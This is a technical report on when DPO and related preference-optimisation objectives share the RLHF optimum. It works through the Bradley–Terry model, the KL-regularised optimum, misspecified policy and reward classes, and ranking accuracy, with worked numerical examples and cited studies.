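# When do alternative preference-optimisation objectives reach the same solution as RLHF?

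## What does RLHF optimise, and what would count as the same solution?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers used it to turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) describes it as the predominant approach for this. RLHF has two learning stages. Developers first use the human comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives a score to each response to a prompt. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores while keeping it close to the model they started from.

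The second stage takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They wrote that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". Many later methods come with some version of that claim. To judge it, we need to know exactly what RLHF optimises and what "same" means, because people use the word in at least five different ways.

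### From comparisons to rewards

RLHF usually starts from a model already trained to imitate good answers. The developers give this model a prompt x, sample two responses and ask a person to pick the better one. Repeating this many times produces a dataset of triples, each containing a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The model being trained is called the policy, and π(y|x) is the probability it assigns to response y given prompt x. The starting model, which is kept fixed, is called the reference policy, π_ref.

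To get from choices to numbers one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a coin toss. A response with a lower reward still wins some of the time, and how often it wins is what carries the information about the size of the gap. (If one response won every comparison, no finite gap would be large enough to fit the data.)

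The reward model is typically the starting language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The developers fit it by maximum likelihood, that is, they choose the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. This amounts to minimising the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

which is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences.

### The objective and its optimum

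With a reward function in hand, the second stage looks for the policy that maximises the RLHF objective:

J(π) = (expected reward of responses sampled from π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to responses that are rare under π_ref. The coefficient β > 0 sets how strongly moving away from π_ref is penalised. The penalty is useful because the reward model was trained only on responses close to those of the starting model, and its scores are unreliable far from them. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

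If π may be any distribution at all, this maximisation has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Fix one prompt and drop it from the notation. Writing r(y) as β·log exp(r(y)/β) lets the reward join the logarithm in the penalty, so that

J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator looks like a probability distribution except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z, so Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), and define

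π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now π* is a proper distribution, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π*, the RLHF optimum, is the unique maximiser, and the maximum score is β·log Z. *EXACT* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, and derives uniqueness from the objective's strict concavity.

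The optimal policy is the reference policy π_ref with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. When β is small, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-reward responses, while a large β keeps the policy close to π_ref. A response with zero probability under π_ref stays at zero whatever its reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a generalised Bayesian update, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood.

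The formula is hard to use directly because Z is a sum over every possible response, and there are too many to enumerate. Z is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses from π_ref, so one can estimate it by sampling, and *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) builds a training method on that fact. It is more common to approach the optimum by trial and error. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most closely associated with RLHF, samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward and the penalty, and adjusts the policy in limited steps. The objective is defined independently of PPO, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls "one approximate optimizer" of it.

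DPO is a loss function over policies. It is the average over the dataset of

−log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with β·log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. That quantity is the policy's implicit reward, the reward function that would make the policy the RLHF optimum. It is unique up to a constant for each prompt.

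### Why a constant makes no difference

This report often uses the phrase "up to a constant for each prompt". Suppose we add 5 to the reward of every response to some prompt. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so they don't change. In the formula for the optimum, every numerator and Z grow by the same factor, exp(5/β), which cancels. The score J goes up by 5 for every policy, so their ranking doesn't change. Rafailov and colleagues prove in general that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt induce the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

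Comparisons between responses to one prompt cannot identify a constant added to all of that prompt's rewards, but the optimal policy does not depend on it. Two methods can therefore agree completely on the policy while their reward functions differ, so equality of rewards is the wrong test of whether they reach the same solution. Doubling all the rewards, however, makes people's predicted choices more decisive and shifts the optimum as far as halving β would.

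### A worked example

All this can be checked by hand in a small example with one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), their rewards are (0, 1, 2), and β = 1. The reference policy therefore gives A most often, although people like it least.

| Response | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref·exp(r) | RLHF optimum | Implicit reward of the optimum |
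|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column sums to Z ≈ 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimum. Each implicit reward is the true reward minus log Z ≈ 1.027, so the differences between responses' rewards are unchanged. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer B to A with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.731, C to B with the same probability, and C to A with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.881.

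The RLHF optimum scores J ≈ 1.027 and still answers A about 18% of the time. Staying at π_ref scores 0.7, its expected reward, because the penalty is zero. The greedy policy, which always answers C, gets the full reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of log 5 ≈ 1.609, so its score of 0.391 is worse than no training.

### Five meanings of "the same"

When someone says that another method reaches the same solution as RLHF, they could mean any of these:

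- Same objective: both methods optimise the same formula.
- Same population optimum: given unlimited data from the sampling distribution and perfect optimisation, both give the same policy.
- Same optimum on a finite dataset: given the same actual comparisons, and still perfect optimisation, both give the same policy.
- Same endpoint of training: real runs, with a real optimiser and a real stopping point, finish at the same policy.
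- Same path of training: the runs pass through the same policies on the way.

Agreement at one place in the list does not secure agreement at the next.

The optimum of a preference-optimisation loss depends on the policies the model can represent and the pairs in the data, as well as on the formula. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, true rewards (2, 3, 1), a uniform reference policy and a model with a single parameter θ, whose probabilities are proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1). In this model, raising the first response relative to the third lowers the second. If almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO makes θ positive even with unlimited data, and the policy favours the first response although the second is the best. If almost all comparisons are between the first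 and second, θ becomes negative. The same loss with the same true rewards therefore has different population optima depending on which pairs are compared. A model that could represent any distribution would not have this problem, provided the data linked all three responses.

In the converse case, which matters more for DPO, two different objectives have the same optimum but can disagree about which policy is better away from it. In the worked example, a policy with probabilities (0.001, 0.35, 0.649) almost never produces response A. Its RLHF score is about 0.836, better than the reference policy's 0.7. Its DPO loss, with unlimited data and the three pairs equally common, is about 1.06, worse than the reference policy's 0.69. Yet the policy in the table is best on both measures. The "same objective" that Rafailov and colleagues claim is therefore, strictly, the same population optimum. That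 is still a substantial claim, but it supports fewer conclusions about a policy that has not reached the optimum.

A shared population optimum also doesn't determine how the methods compare with limited data. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task in which the true reward depends on only k out of d features of a response. Both the reward model and the policy can represent the truth exactly, so RLHF and DPO agree given infinite data. With n comparisons, however, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model constrained to use few features has an error of about (k log d)/n. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, the first is roughly a hundred times the second, ignoring constants. The advantage comes from the constraint on the reward model, so RLHF with an unconstrained fit would not automatically have it.

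Confusing these two meanings can make a theorem look more damaging than it is. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO and RLHF "optimize fundamentally different objectives" whenever the RLHF optimum fails to give a preferred response more probability than the rejected one. This happens in the worked example with β = 3, where the optimum is about (0.382, 0.320, 0.298) and A, the worst response, remains the most likely. But the proof that the methods differ considers pairs with a single label, where y_w always beats y_l. Widening the gap between the two responses then always lowers the DPO loss, so the RLHF optimum for the true rewards cannot minimise it. This step doesn't use the condition on the optimum, so it applies whether or not the condition holds. With unlimited Bradley–Terry data, the rejected response also wins some comparisons,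 and the loss is lowest at the true, finite reward difference. The result seems best read as a comparison between DPO on one-sided data and RLHF with the true rewards. If a reward model were fitted to the same one-sided data, its reward difference would also grow without bound.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that both methods have the same optimum when trained on the same finite dataset, however few comparisons it contains. Their theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, that this set contains the solution, and that optimisation is exact. Under these assumptions, going through a reward model only relabels the parameters, which does not change the maximum-likelihood fit. They also note that in academic, industrial and open-source comparisons, two-stage training on fresh samples from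 the policy has repeatedly beaten training on a fixed dataset. These comparisons do not refute the theorem, because they do not meet all its assumptions. But they do show that we should not infer where a real run ends from the optimum of its loss, since even two runs on the same loss and data end at different policies if one stops early.

Finally, two training runs can converge to the same solution at different speeds. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study DPO in an idealised setting with a separate parameter for each response, rewards between 0 and 1, and exact gradients. They vary only how the algorithm picks pairs to compare, and track the error in the policy's implicit reward differences. When it picks pairs uniformly, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T, so it is below 0.005 after ten steps. When it mixes uniform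 pairs with pairs chosen according to the current policy, convergence is quadratic, so close to the solution each step roughly squares the remaining error. Both versions converge to the RLHF optimum, but after a fixed number of steps they may be at different distances from it, in which case the sampling method affects the final policy.

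## Why does DPO have the same optimum as RLHF under ideal conditions?

The RLHF optimum for a reward function r is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses that is too large to compute. DPO avoids computing Z(x) because Bradley–Terry preferences depend only on differences in reward, and Z(x) contributes the same amount to the reward of every response to x.

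### Deriving the loss

Take the logarithm of the formula, multiply by β and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β·log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x).

This holds for any reward function and its own optimum. Z is still there, but β·log Z(x) depends only on the prompt. So if we write the equation for two responses to the same prompt and subtract, it drops out:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β·log[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β·log[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)].

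Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y₁ is σ of the left side, so it is also σ of the right side. The right side contains only the probabilities that two language models assign to two given responses, which are easy to compute.

Rafailov and colleagues then replace the unknown π* with a trainable policy π and choose its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which gives the DPO loss. Z also cancels when people rank several responses under the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. Each choice is made with probability proportional to exp(reward), so the probability of the whole ranking is a product of ratios, and Z cancels in each one.

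So far we know that π* fits people's preferences. It takes one more step to see that minimising the loss leads to π*. Consider one pair, let p be the probability that people prefer y₁, and let u be the policy's implicit reward for y₁ minus that for y₂. With unlimited data, y₁ wins a fraction p of the comparisons, so the pair's average loss is

−p·log σ(u) − (1 − p)·log σ(−u).

The derivative of the expected loss on a pair with respect to the implicit reward difference u is σ(u) − p, where p is the probability that people prefer the first response. The loss is therefore lowest when σ(u) = p, which means that u equals the log-odds of people's choices. Under Bradley–Terry, these log-odds equal the true reward difference. The RLHF optimum π* has this implicit reward difference on every pair, so it minimises the loss on all pairs at once. If chains of comparisons link all the responses, π* is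 the only policy that does.

The worked example from the previous section can now run in reverse. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and β = 1. Suppose we don't know the rewards and have only the choice frequencies: people prefer B to A 73.1% of the time and C to A 88.1% of the time. The log-odds are 1 and 2. The policy that minimises the loss must then have

- π(B)/π(A) = (0.3/0.5)·e¹ ≈ 1.631
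- π(C)/π(A) = (0.2/0.5)·e² ≈ 2.956

Rescaling (1, 1.631, 2.956) to sum to one gives (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), which is the RLHF optimum. When the three pairs are equally common, the DPO loss is about 0.510 at this optimum and 0.693 at the reference policy. The loss can't fall to zero because people sometimes choose the worse response.

The gradient shows why training stops at this point. Each DPO step raises the winning response's log-probability and lowers the loser's. The step is proportional to a weight, σ(loser's implicit reward − winner's implicit reward), which is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. At the optimum of the example, B beats A in 73.1% of comparisons, each with weight 0.269, and A beats B in 26.9%, each with weight 0.731. Both products are 0.197, so the updates cancel on average. Without the weights, the two sides would stay at 0.731 and 0.269 whatever the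 policy, and the policy would keep moving towards B. Rafailov and colleagues tried an objective without such weights in 2023, and the trained model repeated a single word over and over when summarising forum posts.

### Which reward function a policy represents

DPO searches over policies rather than reward functions, but it can still express any preferences that a reward function can, provided that β > 0 and π_ref gives every response positive probability. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. By the lemmas in the previous section, equivalent functions have the same preference probabilities (Lemma 1) and the same RLHF optimum (Lemma 2). Theorem 1 of Rafailov et al. adds that, under the conditions above, every class of equivalent functions contains one of the form β·log(π/π_ref) for some policy π.

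The theorem follows from the equation for r above. Subtracting β·log Z(x) from any reward function gives an equivalent reward function, which by that equation equals β·log(π*/π_ref).

*Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that each class of reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt contains exactly one implicit reward. If the implicit rewards of π and π′ differed by f(x), then π′(y|x) = π(y|x)·exp(f(x)/β). Both distributions sum to one over y, so exp(f(x)/β) must equal one and f(x) must be zero.

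In the example, the implicit rewards of the optimum, (−1.03, −0.03, 0.97), are the true rewards (0, 1, 2) shifted down by log Z. The size of the shift doesn't measure people's preferences, since the same true rewards would give implicit rewards of (−1.31, −0.31, 0.69) with a uniform reference policy. In both cases, the shift makes the average of exp(implicit reward/β) under π_ref equal to one.

So DPO's change of variables preserves every preference that a reward model could express, as long as π may be any distribution. The positivity condition is mild, because a language model that samples from its full output distribution gives every response some probability. Theorem 1 doesn't address whether a particular network can represent the required π.

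### The same answer on a finite dataset

The argument so far requires unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues prove a result that holds for finite datasets, and their proof shows why unlimited data isn't necessary.

Their Theorem 2.2 sets β = 1 and removes the reference policy by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which favours policies that spread their probability widely. The RLHF optimum over all policies is then proportional to exp(r). The theorem assumes that the possible reward models are exactly the functions log π(y|x), one for each policy π in the policy class Π. Under that assumption, fitting a policy directly by maximum likelihood gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and then doing reinforcement learning.

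First, the reward model and the policy minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they have the same minimiser, and the fitted reward is r̂ = log π̂, where π̂ is the fitted policy. Second, the reinforcement learning stage finds the policy in Π closest, in KL divergence, to the distribution proportional to exp(r̂). Since exp(log π̂) = π̂, which is already in Π, this stage returns π̂. The proof assumes unique minimisers for simplicity, but Swamy and colleagues note that it also works for sets of minimisers. Neither step depends on how many comparisons there are or which responses people compared.

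Theorem 2.3 includes the reference policy again, so the first step no longer holds. DPO fits functions of the form log π − log π_ref, while the reward model still ranges over functions of the form log π. These two sets of functions generally differ when π is restricted to a limited class.

RLHF and DPO can reach different policies even when they use the same data and the optimisation is exact. Suppose there are two responses, y_w and y_l. Let a policy's log-ratio be log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), and suppose Π contains only policies with log-ratios between −1 and 1. The reference policy has a log-ratio of −1, β = 1, and y_w is preferred with log-odds of 2, or in about 88% of comparisons. The reward model can represent a reward gap of at most 1, so RLHF ends at a log-ratio of −1 + 1 = 0. DPO can represent the full gap of 2 by moving the log-ratio from −1 to 1, so it ends at 1.

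Swamy and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the maximum-likelihood solutions over all policies, with and without a reference policy, both lie in Π (a realisability assumption). In the case above, the solution without a reference policy has a log-ratio of 2 and lies outside Π. When both solutions lie in Π, the DPO solution is the reference-free solution multiplied by π_ref and rescaled, and the reinforcement learning stage reaches the same distribution.

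### What the equivalence assumes

Putting the two lines of argument together, DPO and RLHF both arrive at the optimum for people's true rewards under these conditions:

- The policy class contains the RLHF optimum, and the reward model class contains the true reward up to a constant for each prompt.
- The comparisons link all the responses. If people in the worked example compared only A and B, the DPO loss would fix π(B)/π(A) at 1.631 and leave the probability of C open. A reward model would be equally free to give C any score.
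- There is enough data to estimate the preference probabilities, and none of them is 0 or 1. Otherwise the log-odds are infinite and no finite reward gap fits.
- Optimisation is exact, for DPO and for both stages of RLHF.
- Both methods use the same β, the same π_ref and the same direction of KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref). Halving β in the example raises C's probability from 53% to 80%. Keeping β = 1 but reversing the KL gives an optimum of about (0.212, 0.222, 0.566), which no longer has the exponential form that the derivation inverts.

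The condition on preference probabilities is easy to misread because most records in a preference dataset look unanimous. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most datasets have a single rater for each pair or publish only the majority's choice. A recorded win therefore doesn't mean that everyone would choose the same response. The optimal probability ratio is infinite if everyone would, but if one person just happened to choose that response, the remedy is to collect more samples.

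The listed conditions don't require π_ref to be the model that generated the compared responses. When Rafailov and colleagues had no access to that model, they fine-tuned a substitute on the preferred responses and used it as π_ref. If the listed conditions hold, DPO with this substitute has the same optimum as RLHF with the substitute as its reference.

DPO and RLHF can agree without meeting all the ideal conditions. Theorem 2.3 doesn't require broad coverage or a large dataset. With poor data, though, the policy they agree on can be far from the optimum for people's true rewards.

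### Does Bradley–Terry have to be true?

The derivation of DPO assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Swamy and colleagues remark that this assumption is unreasonable when a dataset pools the judgements of many raters. Their objection would be a serious problem if the equivalence between DPO and RLHF depended on the assumption.

DPO and RLHF fit the same logistic model to the same comparisons, and they have the same best fit whether or not the model describes people correctly. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and the three pairs are equally common. No reward function produces these preferences. The best logistic fit gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF returns the reference policy. The DPO loss is lowest when all implicit reward differences are zero, which also gives the reference policy.

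The further claim that the shared solution is optimal for people's true reward does require the Bradley–Terry assumption. In the cyclic example, no such reward exists. Agreement between DPO and RLHF also requires both methods to use the same model of choice. If RLHF's reward model assumed a normal curve instead of a logistic one, its fitted rewards would generally differ from DPO's implicit rewards, and so would the resulting policies.

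### Must the RLHF optimum prefer the preferred response?

In an ICML paper, Yang and colleagues add the condition from the previous section that the RLHF optimum must give the preferred response more probability than the rejected one for every pair in the data. The log-ratio of preferred to rejected probability under the optimum equals the same log-ratio under π_ref plus (reward gap)/β, so the condition fails whenever π_ref favours the rejected response strongly enough to offset the reward term. In Theorem 3.5, they state that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the condition holds for all pairs.

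The derivation above did not use such a condition, and the paper is inconsistent about where it is needed. The main text calls it "essential for the validity of DPO's derivation", while the appendix says that it is "not needed for the substitution itself". Any need for the condition must therefore come from the proof of the theorem.

Yang and colleagues show that the methods differ when the condition fails. Starting from the RLHF optimum, they multiply the preferred response's probability by e^ε and the rejected one's by e^(−ε), then rescale. This raises the log-ratio of the two probabilities by 2ε, so the loss on the pair falls from −log σ(Δr) to −log σ(Δr + 2βε), where Δr is the true reward gap. The RLHF optimum therefore doesn't minimise the DPO loss.

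As the previous section noted, this calculation includes only the comparisons that y_w wins and does not use the assumption that the condition fails. If we also include the comparisons that y_l wins, at their true frequency of 1 − σ(Δr), the total loss is lowest at ε = 0, which is the RLHF optimum.

The calculation would also work for a pair that the RLHF optimum ranks correctly, which would contradict the other half of the theorem, that the methods agree on such pairs. The proof of that half relies on the true preference probability being σ of the optimum's implicit reward difference, which is true of population preferences whichever response the optimum favours. The two halves of the theorem are therefore about different kinds of data.

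DPO and RLHF can have the same optimum even when the condition is violated. Suppose there are only two possible responses, β = 1, the reward gap is 1, and the reference log-ratio is −2. The RLHF optimum then has a log-ratio of −2 + 1 = −1. People choose y_w 73.1% of the time, so the population DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward difference is 1, which also gives a log-ratio of −1.

| Log-ratio of the policy | Probability of y_w | RLHF objective | DPO loss, true preference probabilities | DPO loss, y_w always wins |
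|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (reference) | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.186 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.066 | 0.665 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.731 | −0.276 | 0.855 | 0.049 |

RLHF and population DPO agree exactly, and both still favour the response that people like less. The loss in the last column keeps falling towards zero as the log-ratio grows, so no finite log-ratio minimises it. Yang and colleagues attribute this behaviour to DPO, but the labels cause it, and it would also appear with a reference policy that already favoured y_w.

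They also argue that DPO can get stuck in an "undesirable solution space" because its gradients weaken. This space is the set of policies that have improved on the reference but still prefer the rejected response. In the table, the row with log-ratio −1 belongs to that set. A policy that stops there has found the RLHF optimum.

The equivalence therefore doesn't require this condition. But the condition does describe a property of the solution that the methods share, which matters to anyone who assumes that either method will rank preferred responses first.

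### Ranking accuracy

Chen and colleagues had already studied this property in 2024. They define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs for which the policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Reward accuracy is instead the share for which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. In the case above, the shared optimum has a reward accuracy of 100% and a ranking accuracy of 0%. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users get samples from π, not π/π_ref, though they don't recommend it as a measure of quality.

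They derive one formula for the optimum of both methods. If a fraction α of people prefer y_w, then

π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]·[α/(1 − α)]^(1/β).

The optimum ranks a pair correctly when this exceeds one, which is the same condition that Yang and colleagues give. Chen and colleagues use this condition to compute an idealised ranking accuracy, the score that a perfectly trained policy would get. This benchmark is fair because a ranking error counts against training only if the optimum ranks that pair correctly.

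The tested models, released in 2023 and early 2024, fell far short of the idealised ranking accuracy. On the validation set of the Alpaca Farm preference dataset, four preference-tuned models with about seven billion parameters ranked 40–42% of pairs correctly. The idealised accuracy depends on β, and its median over a range of β values was between 93% and 99%. Length may explain part of the shortfall, because preferred responses tend to be longer, and longer texts have lower total probability. When log-probabilities were divided by length, the models ranked 53–54% of pairs correctly, against idealised medians of 73–98%. The four models included Zephyr and Tulu 2 models trained with DPO as well as Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, so low ranking accuracy isn't limited to DPO.

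The DPO loss can fall while rankings stay wrong. Let c be the log of the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the preferred response's probability under π_ref. The policy ranks the pair correctly only when the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). This threshold is 0.127 for c = 2 and β = 1, as in the last column of the table, and 0.0067 for c = 50 and β = 0.1. When Chen and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings by the time its validation loss was lowest. Training had mostly widened the margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

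Yang and colleagues measured how often the condition fails and reached a very different conclusion about the optimum. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, they report that it fails on 45.5% of pairs, equivalent to an idealised ranking accuracy of 54.5%. The two groups used different models and datasets, but I would first compare how they measured the strength of preferences.

The mean correction (reward gap)/β in their data is only 0.20, so the mean reward gap is 0.02. On the Bradley–Terry scale, people would choose the preferred response 50.5% of the time at that gap. A pair on which people split 73 to 27 would have a correction of 10. If the rewards behind the 45.5% aren't on the log-odds scale, the true violation rate could be much lower. Chen and colleagues may err in the other direction, because they replaced unanimous votes with a proportion just below one. If only a few raters judged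 each pair, this overstates how strongly people prefer the winner.

### Changing the target

If correct ranking is the goal, one can build it into the objective. The method that Yang and colleagues propose, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds γ times the average log-ratio on the training pairs to the RLHF objective. To get a practical loss, they subtract a margin from the implicit reward difference inside the DPO loss:

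margin = γ·[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)].

With population preferences, the margin raises the optimal log-ratio by margin/β. In the two-response case, the log-ratio becomes positive when the margin exceeds 1, which requires γ above about 0.105. CPO then ranks the pair correctly, so it no longer has the RLHF optimum. Taken literally, the formula also gives enormous margins for long responses, because their total probabilities are tiny.

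They describe a second variant, E-CPOC, as provably equivalent to RLHF with an explicit ranking constraint, by which they mean that its optimal log-ratio is at least as large as that of the constrained problem. This one-sided bound is a weaker claim than any of the five meanings of "the same" in the previous section. They haven't yet tested E-CPOC in experiments.

CPO did somewhat better than DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its win rate on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard was 32.6%, against 28.9% for DPO, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, against 25.1%. The difference was much larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately degraded the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20–40% of the data. DPO's length-controlled win rate was then 15–17%, while CPO's was 24–28%. A poor reference policy evidently hurts DPO, but the RLHF optimum depends on π_ref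 in the same way, and neither comparison includes a model trained with RLHF. These results therefore support choosing a different target when the reference is bad, but they don't show that DPO and RLHF have different optima.

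## What if the model cannot represent the RLHF optimum?

The proofs in the previous section require the policy class to contain the RLHF optimum, π*. A real language model may be unable to represent it. The model uses the same parameters for all prompts and responses, so an update that makes one response more likely usually changes the probabilities of others too. If no setting of the parameters gives π*, RLHF and DPO must both end at some other policy, and generally not the same one, even with unlimited data and exact optimisation.

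### Forward and reverse projections

Suppose we want to approximate a target distribution p with a distribution q from a limited class. The forward KL projection is the q that minimises KL(p ‖ q). This divergence is an average over samples from p, so it is large when q gives little probability to outcomes that are common under p. The reverse KL projection minimises KL(q ‖ p), an average over samples from q, which is large when q often produces outcomes that are rare under p. If the class contains p, both projections return p. If p has two separate peaks and q can have only one, the forward projection spreads q over both peaks and the valley between them, while the reverse projection puts q on one peak.

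RLHF's second stage is a reverse projection, meaning that the best policy in a limited class is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). This follows from the identity J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*), shown in the first section, which holds for every policy. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves the result for a slightly more general objective, and Swamy and colleagues prove it for policies that generate one token at a time.

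Fitting to preferences is a forward-KL projection. If people prefer the first response in a pair with probability p, the expected DPO loss is KL(p ‖ σ(u)) plus the entropy of p, where u is the implicit reward difference. The entropy doesn't depend on the policy, so minimising the loss brings the policy's predicted choice probabilities as close as possible to people's actual ones in forward KL. RLHF fits its reward model the same way, using the model's own scores, but then adds a reverse-KL projection onto the policy class, which DPO lacks.

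*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) isolates this difference in a case with two responses per prompt, a reference policy that gives each probability 1/2, and β = 1. It shows that RLHF with the true reward here minimises KL(π ‖ π*), while DPO minimises KL(π* ‖ π). The two objectives have the same minimiser unless the policy is restricted.

RLHF and DPO can reach different solutions when the policy is restricted. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the policy must give response y₁ the same probability on both. On the first prompt, y₁ and y₂ are equally good. On the second, y₁ has a reward of 4 and y₂ a reward of 0, so people choose y₁ 98.2% of the time. RLHF uses the average reward gap, which is 2, and gives y₁ a probability of σ(2) ≈ 0.881. DPO uses the average choice frequency, (50% + 98.2%)/2, and gives it 0.741. If the gap on the second prompt grew from 4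 to 10, the RLHF probability would rise to 0.993, but the DPO probability would rise only to 0.750, because people were already choosing y₁ almost every time on that prompt.

### Which of the two models is too small

Either or both of the models in RLHF might be inadequate. In their study of the performance gap, Shi and colleagues work through the combinations, assuming unlimited comparisons of responses sampled from π_ref. They score each final policy by the RLHF objective under the true reward. The two-prompt example covers all four cases if we vary which models, if any, cannot distinguish the prompts.

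| Which model can't tell the prompts apart | RLHF: probability of y₁ on each prompt | DPO: probability of y₁ on each prompt | Score of RLHF | Score of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.500, 0.982 | 0.500, 0.982 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Policy only | 0.881, 0.881 | 0.741, 0.741 | 1.43 | 1.36 |
| Reward model only | 0.741, 0.741 | 0.500, 0.982 | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| Both | 0.741, 0.741 | 0.741, 0.741 | 1.36 | 1.36 |

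**The policy class is too small.** RLHF is at least as good as DPO here, because its reward model learns the true reward and its second stage then finds the best policy in the class. Shi and colleagues give an example in which DPO does not improve on the reference policy. Three responses have rewards (1, 1, 0), the reference policy is uniform, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1). This policy can make the bad third response rare only by favouring one good response over the other. With β = 0.1, RLHF does that and scores about 0.89. The DPO loss treats the two good responses symmetrically, so for any β its minimum is at θ = 0, the reference policy, which scores 0.67.

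Online DPO, which collects preferences on pairs sampled from the policy as it changes, does not always fix this. Shi and colleagues tested it numerically with rewards (12, 12, 0), β = 1 and θ limited to the range −2 to 2. Their sampler, PILAF, mixes pairs from the current policy with pairs from two altered versions of it, one with its departures from π_ref amplified and one with them reduced. Online DPO ended at the same policy as DPO, which scores 8, while the best policy in the class scores about 9.9. PILAF is designed to make each DPO step approximate a step on the RLHF objective, but the guarantee applies only when the implicit rewards are already close to the true ones. The error bound also grows roughly exponentially with the range of the rewards, so it is of little use in this example.

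**The reward class is too small.** In this case DPO is at least as good as RLHF, because it can reach π* directly, while RLHF's policy stage can only optimise the learned reward. In an example with the same three responses, the policy is unrestricted, but the third response's reward must be the average of the other two. The best fit gives all three the same reward, so RLHF returns the reference policy.

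This case has some practical relevance because developers have used reward models much smaller than their policies. Shi and colleagues cite the 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. But they expect the policy to be the more likely bottleneck when the two models are the same size, because it has to encode token-level values as well as the reward of a finished response (a later section covers this).

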